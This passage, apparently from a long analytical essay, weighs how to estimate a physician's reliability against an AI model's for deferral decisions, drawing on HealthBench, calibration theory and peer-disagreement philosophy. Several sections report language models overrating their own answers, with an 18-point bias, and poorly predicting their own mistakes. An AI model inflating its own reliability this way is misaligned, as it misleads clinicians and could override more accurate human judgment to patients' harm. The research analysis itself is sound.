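*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) is the most recent of these analyses. HealthBench tests how well AI models respond to health questions. The paper analyzes the part of HealthBench in which 186 physicians judged whether a model's response met a particular criterion. This part has 34 criteria and 60,896 judgments of 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion.

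The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in these judgments, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% measures differences in leniency, so it doesn't rule out that accuracy depends on the person. Physicians differed little in how often they marked a criterion as met, typically by about 7 percentage points. But two physicians who each pass 77% of the responses could still disagree about which ones deserve it, and one of them could be right far more often. HealthBench has no independent right answers for these judgments, so it can't show which physician is more accurate.

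The HealthBench residual and the 80% from the Canadian exams measure different things, although Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as specific to the case and find it strikingly consistent with the Canadian figure. Only the HealthBench residual includes how hard a question is for everyone, because the statistical model behind it had a term for each criterion but none for each case. A response that every physician would fail on some criterion adds to the residual even though nobody disagrees about it.

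The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of what the residual contains. When two physicians judged the same case, they disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half of that rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. The other 39% is variation between cases, including the 15.8% from the criteria. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% from the 61% leaves about 59% for pairing and occasion together:

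| | Person | Question | Pairing and occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch example | 2% | 37% | 60% |
| Korean nursing exam | 1% | 26% | 73% |
| HealthBench judgments | 2% | 39% | 59% |

In the Rasch example, the last column is entirely chance, with no pairing. The HealthBench figures are almost identical, so they give no evidence that physicians have particular strengths and weaknesses. They don't rule them out either, because no physician judged the same case twice.

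Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable effect of specialty on disagreement (p = 0.40), and so no evidence that specialists judge differently within their own field. The test was weak because the data didn't include physicians' specialties. The researchers inferred them from the cases each physician had judged, which a language model had sorted by specialty. The evidence for each physician's specialty was only moderate, and the researchers acknowledge they could have missed a real effect.

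Predicting which cases physicians would disagree about from simple features of the text, such as word counts, reached an AUROC of 0.58. Using numerical summaries of the full text reached only 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Similar predictions for photographs of the retina had worked much better.

Most cases had only two physicians, so whether they disagreed was partly luck. If each physician has a 50% chance of passing a response, they will still agree half the time, so even a perfect measure of how contested a case is would often mispredict whether they disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas also didn't ask a strong language model to rate the cases directly, a method that had worked much better than surface features on medical exams.

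Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the health question was unclear or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% when a separate group of physicians had found no uncertainty in it. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, the rate was 13.4%. So a model could usefully look for what a case description leaves out, though missing or unclear information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

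### Predicting one physician on one case

The chess results support using difficulty to choose which of many decisions to check, but they are much less helpful for choosing between two people who have answered the same question. In the Rasch example, average difficulty gives both people a 0.81 chance of getting the easy item right, when their real chances are 0.88 and 0.73. Even a rough measure of ability would show which of them is more likely to be right.

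The medical exam results suggest that a single ability score may not be enough, but they don't show that a longer record of a physician's answers would improve on it. Past answers to very similar questions could improve the estimate a lot if much of the inconsistency between questions is stable, but would add little beyond the physician's average if it is mostly chance. The 1985 experiment suggests it is mostly chance, though its scores may have been unreliable.

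HealthBench contains physicians' opinions about AI models' responses, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy than its size suggests. It is useful here mainly because it shows that physicians with similar habits overall can still often disagree about individual cases. An estimator would need information about why they disagree before it could determine who is right.

The best evidence of how much chance affects specialists' answers comes from giving them the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous, pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time, so even a pathologist's own diagnosis of a slide would be a poor guide to their next diagnosis of it. Radiologists diagnosing tuberculosis were much more consistent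 with themselves.

A hospital could check whether its physicians repeat their mistakes by mixing a few cases they have already read in with new ones. If a physician usually makes the same mistakes again, their record is worth studying in detail. If the mistakes differ between readings, a second reading would help more than a better estimate of the physician's reliability.

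## Whether an estimate for one person and one question can be checked

If a physician rereads an old case, the hospital learns how consistent she is, but not whether she had a 70% chance of being right the first time. She was either right or wrong, and either result is compatible with an estimate of 40%, 70% or 90%. Sceptics conclude that nobody ever tests such an estimate directly.

Asking her the same question many times would not show whether the estimate was right if earlier attempts affect later ones. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a student, Karl, who retakes a statistics exam many times, gaining confidence with each pass and losing it with each failure. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball (a pass) and one green ball (a failure). After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. Karl's chance of passing the first exam is 1/2,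 but his pass rate over many exams could settle anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, because early results affect later ones. He could end up passing 90% of his exams.

A record of many different questions also leaves unclear whether the person was equally likely to be right on each one. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate the problem with the weather. Perhaps the chance of rain is 1/2 every day, or perhaps God picked half of all days at random in advance and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Rainfall records would look the same either way. Similarly, if a physician is right in half her cases, her record doesn't show whether she had an even chance in each case or was certain to be right in some and wrong in the others. Having her read an old X-ray again could help to resolve this, but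 a patient she has already treated can't return with the same untreated illness.

### One physician in several groups

The usual substitute for repeated answers is the success rate of a reference class, and a person belongs to many of these. Suppose a liver specialist diagnoses a liver patient during a night shift, and her hospital has these (invented) records:

| Reference class | Scored answers | Right |
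|---|---|---|
| Liver specialists on liver cases | 2,000 | 85% |
| Physicians at this hospital on night shifts | 900 | 62% |
| Her own answers on all cases | 80 | 75% |
| Her own answers on liver cases at night | 3 | 67% |

The last row fits best, but it has only three answers, which is almost no evidence. The other rows have enough answers but differ by up to 23 percentage points. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable data, but that doesn't settle the choice here because neither liver specialists nor night-shift physicians are a subset of the other. A statistical model could combine the effects of specialty and night work, but only by assuming something like night work reducing specialists' accuracy as much as everyone else's, and three answers are too few to test that.

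Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a well-known example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people there, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian boy scout, so his chance of having paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is grouped with everyone there, the scouts or the Canadians. In this example the counts happen to settle the question, which hospital records will rarely do. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred.

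Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects other views of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. If we treat a probability as a degree of belief, we face a similar choice when we decide what to believe before seeing the data. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a related point about medicine, where calling the 70% a belief still leaves open which facts should constrain it. Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, the specialist's chance of being right is always relative to a description of her. She has one chance given that she is a liver specialist and another given that she is working at night.

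*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no problem, because probabilities depend on how a model represents an event. That may be philosophically right, but the hospital still has to choose a description before it can act, because estimates of 85% and 62% could lead to different treatment.

Dawid doubts that the rate would settle to a limit, which he calls "deep" risk, as we added more facts about the physician and the case. Each added fact shrinks the matching group until only the person is left, so it would be hard even to look for evidence of such a limit. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) raises the same doubt about patients. Valid methods can give one patient very different risks, and the paper considers the possibility that the patient has no single true risk.

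### What calibration leaves open

Suppose the specialist gets 95 of 100 liver questions right and 65 of 100 questions about other organs, for a total of 160 out of 200. A "flat" predictor gives her a 0.80 chance on every question. A "split" predictor gives 0.95 for liver questions and 0.65 for the others. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each chance they give equals the fraction of those questions she got right.

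Checking liver questions separately reveals the flat predictor's error, since it expected 80 right answers there and got 95. Its average squared error is also higher, at 0.16 compared with 0.1375 for the split predictor. *Beyond calibration* (2022) studies this kind of difference, here 0.0225, as "grouping loss", the extra error from giving the same number to answers with different chances of being right. Image and language networks in that study still had a lot of it after recalibration. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models' confidence in their own answers.

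But the split predictor could have the same fault. Perhaps she got all 50 daytime liver questions right and 45 of the 50 at night. Then 1.00 and 0.90 would be better than 0.95 for both. We could keep dividing until each group held a single answer, with a success rate of 0 or 1. A predictor that gave 1 to each of the 160 right answers and 0 to each of the 40 wrong ones would also be perfectly calibrated. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, *Beyond calibration* can estimate only a minimum for the grouping loss. A high minimum is a reason to reject a predictor, but a low one doesn't show that its individual probabilities are right.

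Dawid describes a series of increasingly strict tests, ending with calibration in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Two forecasters who use the same information and both pass this last test must eventually agree. This result derives individual probabilities from group frequencies alone, but it holds only in the limit of infinite data. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people would not affect whether a forecaster passes, so the test never determines the probability for one physician and one patient.

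More data doesn't always help either. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that when no two cases share a description, and we assume nothing about how the probability depends on the description, a confidence interval for that probability has a minimum width that no amount of data can reduce. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that the interval can shrink if the number of possible descriptions is far below the square of the number of scored cases, because some descriptions then repeat. With 1,000 scored cases the square is a million, so 20 yes-or-no findings, which allow about a million descriptions, are too many to meet this condition. To get around the limit, we have to assume that similar cases have similar probabilities, and the estimate then depends on how well that assumption holds.

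### Predictions that survive an audit

Computer scientists have responded by proposing a weaker standard than matching the true probabilities. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board sees patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes that a computer drew at random using the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell whether the outcomes are real.

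The same audit would work for a physician's answers. For every test A in a set that the board chooses, the two kinds of record must satisfy:

|P(A outputs 1 on a real record) − P(A outputs 1 on a simulated record)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the board will tolerate. Let A output 1 when the question is about a liver and the answer is marked right. A outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 on real records and 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 on records simulated from the flat predictor. The difference is 0.075, so the flat predictor fails if ε is 0.05. The split predictor passes this test.

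Dwork and colleagues define four levels of audit. At the first, the board sees only the records. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each record. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. The second level is closely related to multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a chosen collection. At the first two levels, a suitable predictor always exists, and its size grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε makes it up to four times larger. At the last two, the size can grow far faster, and under plausible assumptions no method can avoid this.

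The number of scored answers needed is more manageable. According to Roth and Tolbert, the number needed for multicalibration grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the part of the requirement that depends on the number of groups. Small groups require collecting many more answers overall. If a group provides one answer in a thousand, getting 150 answers from it takes about 150,000 in total.

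A predictor that passes the board's tests could still fail others. If a physician's successes and failures follow a pattern too complicated for any of those tests to detect, a predictor that gives 0.5 every time will pass, even if every result was certain in advance.

### Making two predictors agree

Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Sandroni that if a test of a single forecaster is sure to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about them can also find a way to pass it. Comparing two forecasters avoids this problem, because when they repeatedly give different probabilities for the same answers, they can't both be right.

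Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It finds the answers on which two predictors differ by more than ε, splits them by which predictor is higher, and measures the real success rate in each part. At least one part must be fairly large. The two average predictions in that part differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by more than ε/2. The procedure shifts that predictor's numbers to match the observed rate and repeats.

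With ε at 0.1, the flat and split predictors differ on every question. On the non-liver questions, the flat predictor gives 0.80 and the observed rate is 0.65, so the procedure lowers the flat predictor's estimate by 0.15, which reduces its squared error by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. The next round raises its estimate for liver questions to 0.95 and reduces the error by the same amount. The predictors now agree, and the flat predictor's error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.1375.

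Each correction lowers a predictor's error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. The two resulting predictors are guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the originals and to rarely disagree by more than ε, but their estimates may still be wrong. For example, if both predictors gave the same fixed estimate in every case, they would agree from the start and the process would not improve either one.

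Roth and Tolbert estimate how many scored cases the procedure needs when two predictors start with squared errors of at most 0.1. To have 95% confidence that the predictors end up within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, it needs about 34,000 scored cases that neither predictor has trained on. This estimate leaves out the constants in the formula, so the real number could be considerably larger. The flat predictor's starting error of 0.16 would raise the estimate to about 43,000. A physician who answered 20 scored questions every working day would take more than eight years to provide that many.

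Many physicians could provide the data together, but the guarantee would then cover the group rather than each physician. Suppose 200 physicians each contribute 170 answers, for a total of 34,000. The predictors might still disagree on 5% of the answers, which could be every answer from ten of the physicians. Roth and colleagues discuss this objection through the example of a man named Kasey, one of the few people on whom the models still disagree. They reply that such people are rare enough that an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts. That would be a sensible use of the disagreement, but it doesn't produce a probability for Kasey.

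Large conflicts between equally accurate models may be less common than theory allows. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that even when many such models exist, their predictions can overlap so much that they conflict far less than in the worst case.

### How many answers one person must give

For a single person, the simplest claim to test is an average success rate. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the specialist is right 80% of the time or only 70%. It uses a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if her true rate is 80%. The standard formula is:

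n = ((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7))² ≈ 152

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. She therefore has to answer about 150 questions. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| True success rate | Rate to rule out | Scored answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | about 40 |
| 80% | 70% | about 150 |
| 80% | 75% | about 560 |

These figures are for one kind of question. Testing her separately on ten kinds would take about 1,500 answers. At five scored answers a week, that is nearly six years, and her skill could change in that time.

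The test questions also have to be comparable with the ones the hospital cares about. In the Rasch model, making every question about half a unit easier raises a 70% chance of success to 80%. Slightly easier test cases could therefore create the whole difference the hospital is trying to detect, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

With fewer answers, we can at least measure how much an estimate depends on luck. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) points out that models learn probabilities from single yes-or-no outcomes, and proposes measuring how much their predictions could change if those outcomes had been different. For example, if a resident got 40 of 50 photographs right, redrawing the 50 results with an 80% chance of success each time would typically give a rate between 74% and 86%.

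### Cases with no agreed answer

All of this requires someone who can mark the answers. People often consult experts because nobody knows the answer, and in medicine it may never be known. Researchers then use a panel's verdict or, as in the eardrum study, keep only cases on which specialists agree, so the resulting score may be a poor guide to reliability on the hardest cases.

An answer key with some mistakes also makes people harder to tell apart. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the key is wrong on 10% of them, independently of the physician's errors. A physician who is right 80% of the time will score 74% on average (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one who is right 70% of the time will score 66%. Telling them apart now takes about 260 answers instead of 150. If the panel shares the physician's misconceptions, the score will be too high, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

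### Scores from only some of the cases

A system that assigns each case to a person also determines whose answers the hospital can score. If it sends a radiologist only fracture cases, her record won't show how well she identifies enlarged hearts.

This can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the radiologist is right about 80% of heart cases and an AI model about 70%. The system sends her five heart cases and stops if she gets three or fewer right. This will happen 26% of the time. The system will then never collect the answers that would have shown she was the better choice.

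Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study the reverse problem, in which a system learns how accurate a language model is. The system gets the right answer only if it sends the question to an expert, and only when the expert reaches that question in the queue. If it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it stops sending questions to the expert and never gets the answers that would correct its estimate.

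To avoid this, their method uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, if the model was right on 45 of the first 50 reviewed answers at some level of confidence, the formula treats its accuracy there as about 57% instead of 90%. The system therefore keeps consulting the expert until it has more evidence, unless the queue is too long. A system learning about a person could instead start with a high estimate of the person's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues don't test this, because they assume that experts are always right.

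### How scoring and AI advice change answers

Scoring people may also change what they do. A physician who knows the hospital is scoring her may take more time, avoid difficult patients, or order an extra scan. Her measured rate would then reflect her work under observation, which could be better or worse than her ordinary work.

If a physician sees a model's answer before giving her own, her score no longer measures only her own judgment. If she usually adopts the model's answer, her success rate will be close to the model's, even if she would do much worse alone. The hospital can avoid this by recording her answer before showing her the model's, and scoring any revised answer separately. But her unaided success rate still doesn't apply to the answers she keeps after seeing the model disagree, as the professors' results in the eardrum study showed.

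### Claims that remain testable

Dawid rejects the idea that an individual has an objective risk, but he still thinks we can judge a forecaster over many forecasts. The same applies to an AI model that estimates people's reliability. We can test the claim that roughly 80% of the answers it rates at about 0.8 are right, and that this also holds for specialists, junior residents and night shifts. The claim should state what information the model used, and the testers should choose the groups before seeing the results.

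Researchers can also test whether one estimator is better than another, sometimes with little data. If the split predictor's probabilities are correct, about 190 scored answers, half of them about livers, give an 80% chance of showing that its squared error is lower than the flat predictor's. When the predictors cover many physicians, those answers could come from 190 different people, so no physician would have to answer 150 questions. But the result would provide almost no information about any one of them.

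Dawid also describes a trade-off in how much information the estimator should use. A model that uses only a physician's specialty and the type of case is fairly easy to check, because many answers share the same description. A model that also uses her sleep, her last ten patients and the wording of her notes might be more accurate, but few or no other answers would match on all those details. A hospital could reasonably choose the simpler model because its estimates can be checked, and accept that the estimate for her is only an average over physicians and cases with the same description.

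## Comparing the person's reliability with the model's own

When a physician and an AI model give different answers, which one a hospital should follow depends on both the physician's chance of being right and the model's, so the deferral rule compares the two. Even a well-tested estimate that the physician has an 80% chance of being right is not enough by itself. The disagreement also changes how likely each of them is to be right, as it did in the eardrum study.

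### When exactly one of them is right

Suppose a physician and a model each say whether an X-ray shows a fracture. There are only two possible answers, so if they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let h be the physician's chance of being right before anyone sees either answer, m the model's chance, and b the chance that both are right. The physician alone is right with probability h − b, and the model alone with probability m − b. So:

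P(physician right, given disagreement) = (h − b) / ((h − b) + (m − b))

If their errors are independent, b is h × m. Here is the result for three physicians and a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Physician (h) | Both right (b) | Only the physician right | Only the model right | Physician's chance, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
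| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A physician who is right 80% of the time is therefore probably wrong when she disagrees with this model. The result also depends heavily on h, and the earlier Rasch examples showed how easily an estimate of h can be off by 0.1.

In practice, the second physician and the model will misread some of the same X-rays. If b is 0.76 instead of 0.72, her chance falls from 31% to 22%. If she is right only about X-rays that the model also gets right, b is 0.8 and her chance is zero. If the two are never wrong about the same X-ray, b is 0.7 and her chance is 33%. The model is still more likely to be right in every case, because subtracting the same b from h and m can't change which is larger.

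Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, on 3,957 items from tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8%, whereas independent errors would give 40.8%. The committee alone was right on 12.7% and Sonnet alone on 15.5%, so when exactly one was right, it was the committee 45% of the time. With independent errors, that share would have been similar (47%), but exactly one would have been right on 46% of all items instead of 28%.

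If the Rasch model describes both the physician and the AI model, and each question is equally hard for both, the difficulty cancels out of the formula. The physician's chance of being right when they disagree then depends only on the gap in ability. Suppose the physician's ability is 1 and the AI model's is 2. Their chances of answering correctly are 0.73 and 0.88 on a question of difficulty 0, and 0.50 and 0.73 on a question of difficulty 1. In both cases, the physician has a 27% chance of being right if they disagree. But many questions that people find hard are easy for AI models, so the cancellation will rarely be exact. Knowing which questions are unusually hard for one side would help most.

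### When both may be wrong

The formula fails when there are many possible answers, since two different diagnoses can both be wrong. Suppose the physician is right in 50% of cases, the model is right in 60%, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 30% of cases, only the physician in 20%, only the model in 30%, and neither in 20%. If their wrong diagnoses never match, they disagree in 70% of cases. When they disagree, the physician is right 29% of the time, the model 43%, and neither 29%. The formula would put the physician's chance of being right at 40%.

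The model is still more likely than the physician to be right here, but its chance of being right is below 50%. A hospital that only asked which of the two to follow would miss this reason to get a third opinion or another test.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of language models trained for the task with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models were right about 56 pitches and the experts about 37. The models alone were right about 32, the experts alone about 13, and neither about 20. When the two sides disagreed, the experts were right 20% to 29% of the time, and neither side was right up to 31% of the time. The exact figures depend on how often both sides gave the same wrong verdict.

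### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call a similar problem "peer disagreement". In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), two people count as peers on a question if each is equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree about it. In the formula, this means h equals m.

Elga argues for the "equal weight view". On this view, when you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Despite the name, the two sides' weights can be unequal. If you expected an adviser to be right in 31% of your disagreements, you should give her a 31% chance of being right when one arises.

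The probability that the other person is the one mistaken can depend on the circumstances. In one of Elga's examples, your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be the one mistaken if you disagreed in the heat. When you do disagree in the heat, you should be 80% confident that the mistake is hers. For a physician, the relevant circumstance might be the last hour of a night shift.

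Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After many disagreements, that friend would be almost certain of having the better record and would conclude, from the disagreements alone, that he was the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be just as absurd if that friend really were the better judge.

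An AI model that marks a physician's answers against its own can't discover that she is more reliable than it is. Suppose the model is right about 90% of X-rays and the physician is right about all of them. By the model's marking, she scores 90% and the model scores 100%. Marking more cases this way would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The usual objection to this view is that it forbids learning from the reasoning itself. A model that has correctly learned that copper contraceptives don't raise the risk of blood clots can pinpoint the mistake of the candidate who chose the clot. It seems perverse to ignore that and fall back on the candidate's average. Elga describes a rival "right-reasons" view, on which someone who has in fact assessed the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion. This view is hard to apply to an AI model because a model that had learned something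 false about copper would also report finding a mistake.

Elga allows some of this evidence. In his example, two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first friend may favor his own answer, because he would have expected to be right in any disagreement where the other answer struck him as insane. But if the second friend finds $28 equally insane, and each has been right in about half of their past disputes of this kind, he should consider them equally likely to be right. Elga rules out counting the detailed reasoning among the circumstances, since judging it would mean working through the disputed question again.

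This suggests a way to use the reasoning without relying on the model's own assessment of whether it is right. When the model claims to have found a specific mistake in the physician's rationale, outside graders could check how often such claims were correct in earlier cases. If 85 of 100 were correct, the next claim would deserve about 85% confidence, however convincing it sounded.

### Estimating the model's chance from its record

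A hospital can measure an AI model's accuracy far more easily than a physician's. A model can answer 10,000 questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. Luck would then typically move a measured success rate of 90% by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for the resident with 50 marked answers. The model's record goes out of date when its developer releases a new version, but the hospital can repeat the test.

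The harder part is estimating the model's chance of being right on one question. A hospital could ask the model, but its difficulty ratings are a poor guide to its own mistakes, and it may be no better than another model at predicting them. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in September 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained two large models to predict which questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Llama3-70B would get right. Given only the questions, Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, predicted them with 78.2% accuracy. When both were also given Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers.

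Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models. It predicted which answers were correct better than eight separate copies that were each trained on a single model's answers. For Google's Gemma3-27B, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.811 for the copy trained only on Gemma's answers. Its accuracy was 83.6%, but a program that always predicted "right" would have scored 78.8%, because Gemma got that share of the questions right. Its probabilities were well calibrated, differing from the actual success rate by about 3 percentage points on average.

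The method transferred well to models not used in training, but less well to new sets of questions. In this study, marked answers from 5% of a new set were enough to correct the calibration. A hospital would therefore need marked cases of its own, though perhaps not many.

Similarly, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' own reports were almost useless for predicting how they would behave on a range of tests, scoring 0.04 on average. The average behavior of other models was a much better predictor, scoring 0.53.

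### Predicting when a model beats another forecast

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), the subject is the comparison itself. The study used 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. Four open-weight language models gave their own probabilities without seeing that outside forecast or searching for information. The researchers then tested which signals predicted that a model's forecast would turn out closer to the truth than the outside one:

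| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.463 to 0.501 |
| Size of the disagreement | 0.589 |
| The model's own estimate of its chance of beating the outside forecast | 0.594 |
| Estimate fitted to past results against outside forecasts | 0.681 |

The model's stated confidence did no better than guessing. Asking the model to compare itself with the outside forecast helped a little, and past comparative results helped more. The 0.681 figure may somewhat overstate that lead because it pools all four models, so knowing which model is generally better can raise it, while the confidence figures each cover a single model.

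Tiwari and colleagues also found that a less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast. The best single model had an average squared error 25% higher than that of the calibration-adjusted outside forecasts. Yet combining the models' forecasts with the outside ones, using weights learned from earlier questions, gave an error 3.35% lower than that of the outside forecasts alone. If a market gives 70%, a model gives 55% and the model's weight is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. This improves on the market if the model tends to differ from it in the right direction, even when the model usually goes too far. The average weight on the models was about 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in those with the most.

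On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was about the same size, but its 95% interval included zero, so the result still needs confirmation. The comparison was also with a crowd rather than a named person. A crowd averages away many individual mistakes, so a language model might add more to one physician's judgment, but this study can't show that. A hospital also can't average two diagnoses that need different treatments the way it can average two probabilities.

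### A comparison with individual people

The most direct test of a personal comparison is older and much smaller. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts about them, such as age and occupation. Each participant judged 20 cases. A program turned these judgments into if-then rules, which the participant could correct.

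The program estimated the participant's chance of being right on a new case by checking how often the rules gave the right answer on the ten most similar cases with known incomes. Closer cases counted for more, and distant ones pulled the estimate toward 50%. The program then compared this estimate with the confidence of a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time.

With 30 participants, comparing the two estimates identified who was right in 76.4% of the cases where only the person or only the AI model was right. Relying only on the model's confidence, and choosing the person's answer whenever it was below 0.7, did so in 66.7% of those cases. In another experiment, with 293 people, using both estimates made participants' trust in the model more appropriate, especially when the model was wrong.

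This shows that a personal comparison can work, at least for lay people on a simple task where the system can look up similar cases with known answers. A more recent and much larger attempt by Shi and colleagues gained nothing. Perfect choices between the committees and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and other settings, choosing between human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Even that figure is generous, because it uses the selection rule that did best on the test questions in each combination. However, Shi and colleagues compared models with committees and had no long record of any one rater.

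### The model as judge in its own case

If the model estimates both the person's chance of being right and its own, it may favor itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested for this kind of bias in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six open-weight models all four answer options to MMLU questions, presenting each option both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message.

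When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was 18 points higher on average for answers that appeared as their own. With verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

An 18-point bias in the model's estimate of its own reliability can reverse a decision. Suppose the physician has a 0.80 chance of being right and the model has a 0.75 chance. If their errors are independent, she is right in 57% of their disagreements on a two-option question. If the model instead puts its own chance at 0.93, the formula gives a 23% chance that she is right when they disagree.

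Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the bias without retraining, but the model remains overconfident. The confidence that models gave to the four options should add up to 100%, but the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. *Nudgeability* (2026) also reports that reasoning models follow signals of confidence without tracking their own competence. The wording of a prompt could therefore change the model's estimate of its own reliability, and with it the comparison to the person's.

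There is little evidence on how models rank their own reliability against that of real people. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared models' confidence when answering as themselves with their confidence when playing an expert, a layman or a random person. Since the same model played every part, the experiment can't show whether a model would correctly rank a real person, such as a physician, against itself.

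### Linked errors

Errors in the two estimates may also be linked. If a model mistakes a misleading question for an easy one, it will overestimate both the physician's chance of being right and its own. This does limited harm to the comparison. For example, if both chances are really 0.6 and the model estimates both at 0.8, the formula still gives 50%.

Linked errors in opposite directions distort the comparison much more. A model that is wrongly sure of its answer will overestimate its own chance of being right and, if it judges the physician by her answer, underestimate hers. If both chances are really 0.8 but the model puts its own at 0.9 and hers at 0.7, its estimate of the chance that she is right when they disagree falls from 50% to 21%.

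Uncertainty about the model's quality is also harder to deal with when people and models make the same mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who can see an AI forecast but doesn't know how closely such forecasts track the truth. If she knew, she could benefit from any new information in the forecast. Without knowing this, she can still be sure of gaining something if the forecast is at least slightly informative and the model's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, she can be sure of gaining only when her own forecasts are noisy enough, and the model's informative enough, to outweigh the effect of the shared errors. In the forecasting data that Byun and Wilder examined, people's and language models' errors did tend to go in the same direction. Prompting the models to look for factors that others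 had missed reduced this tendency but didn't consistently remove it.

People may also overlook how much of their information the AI already has. In the theoretical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who ignores this overlap can do worse with AI help than the better of the two would alone. The more information they have in common, the smaller the range of AI ability for which working together helps.

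### What the person knows and the model doesn't

A physician may have examined the patient, while the model has only the notes. Suppose she finds something decisive in 20% of cases and is always right in those. She is right in 75% of the other cases, so her overall rate is 80%. The model is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case. The question has two possible answers, and within each kind of case the physician's errors are independent of the model's.

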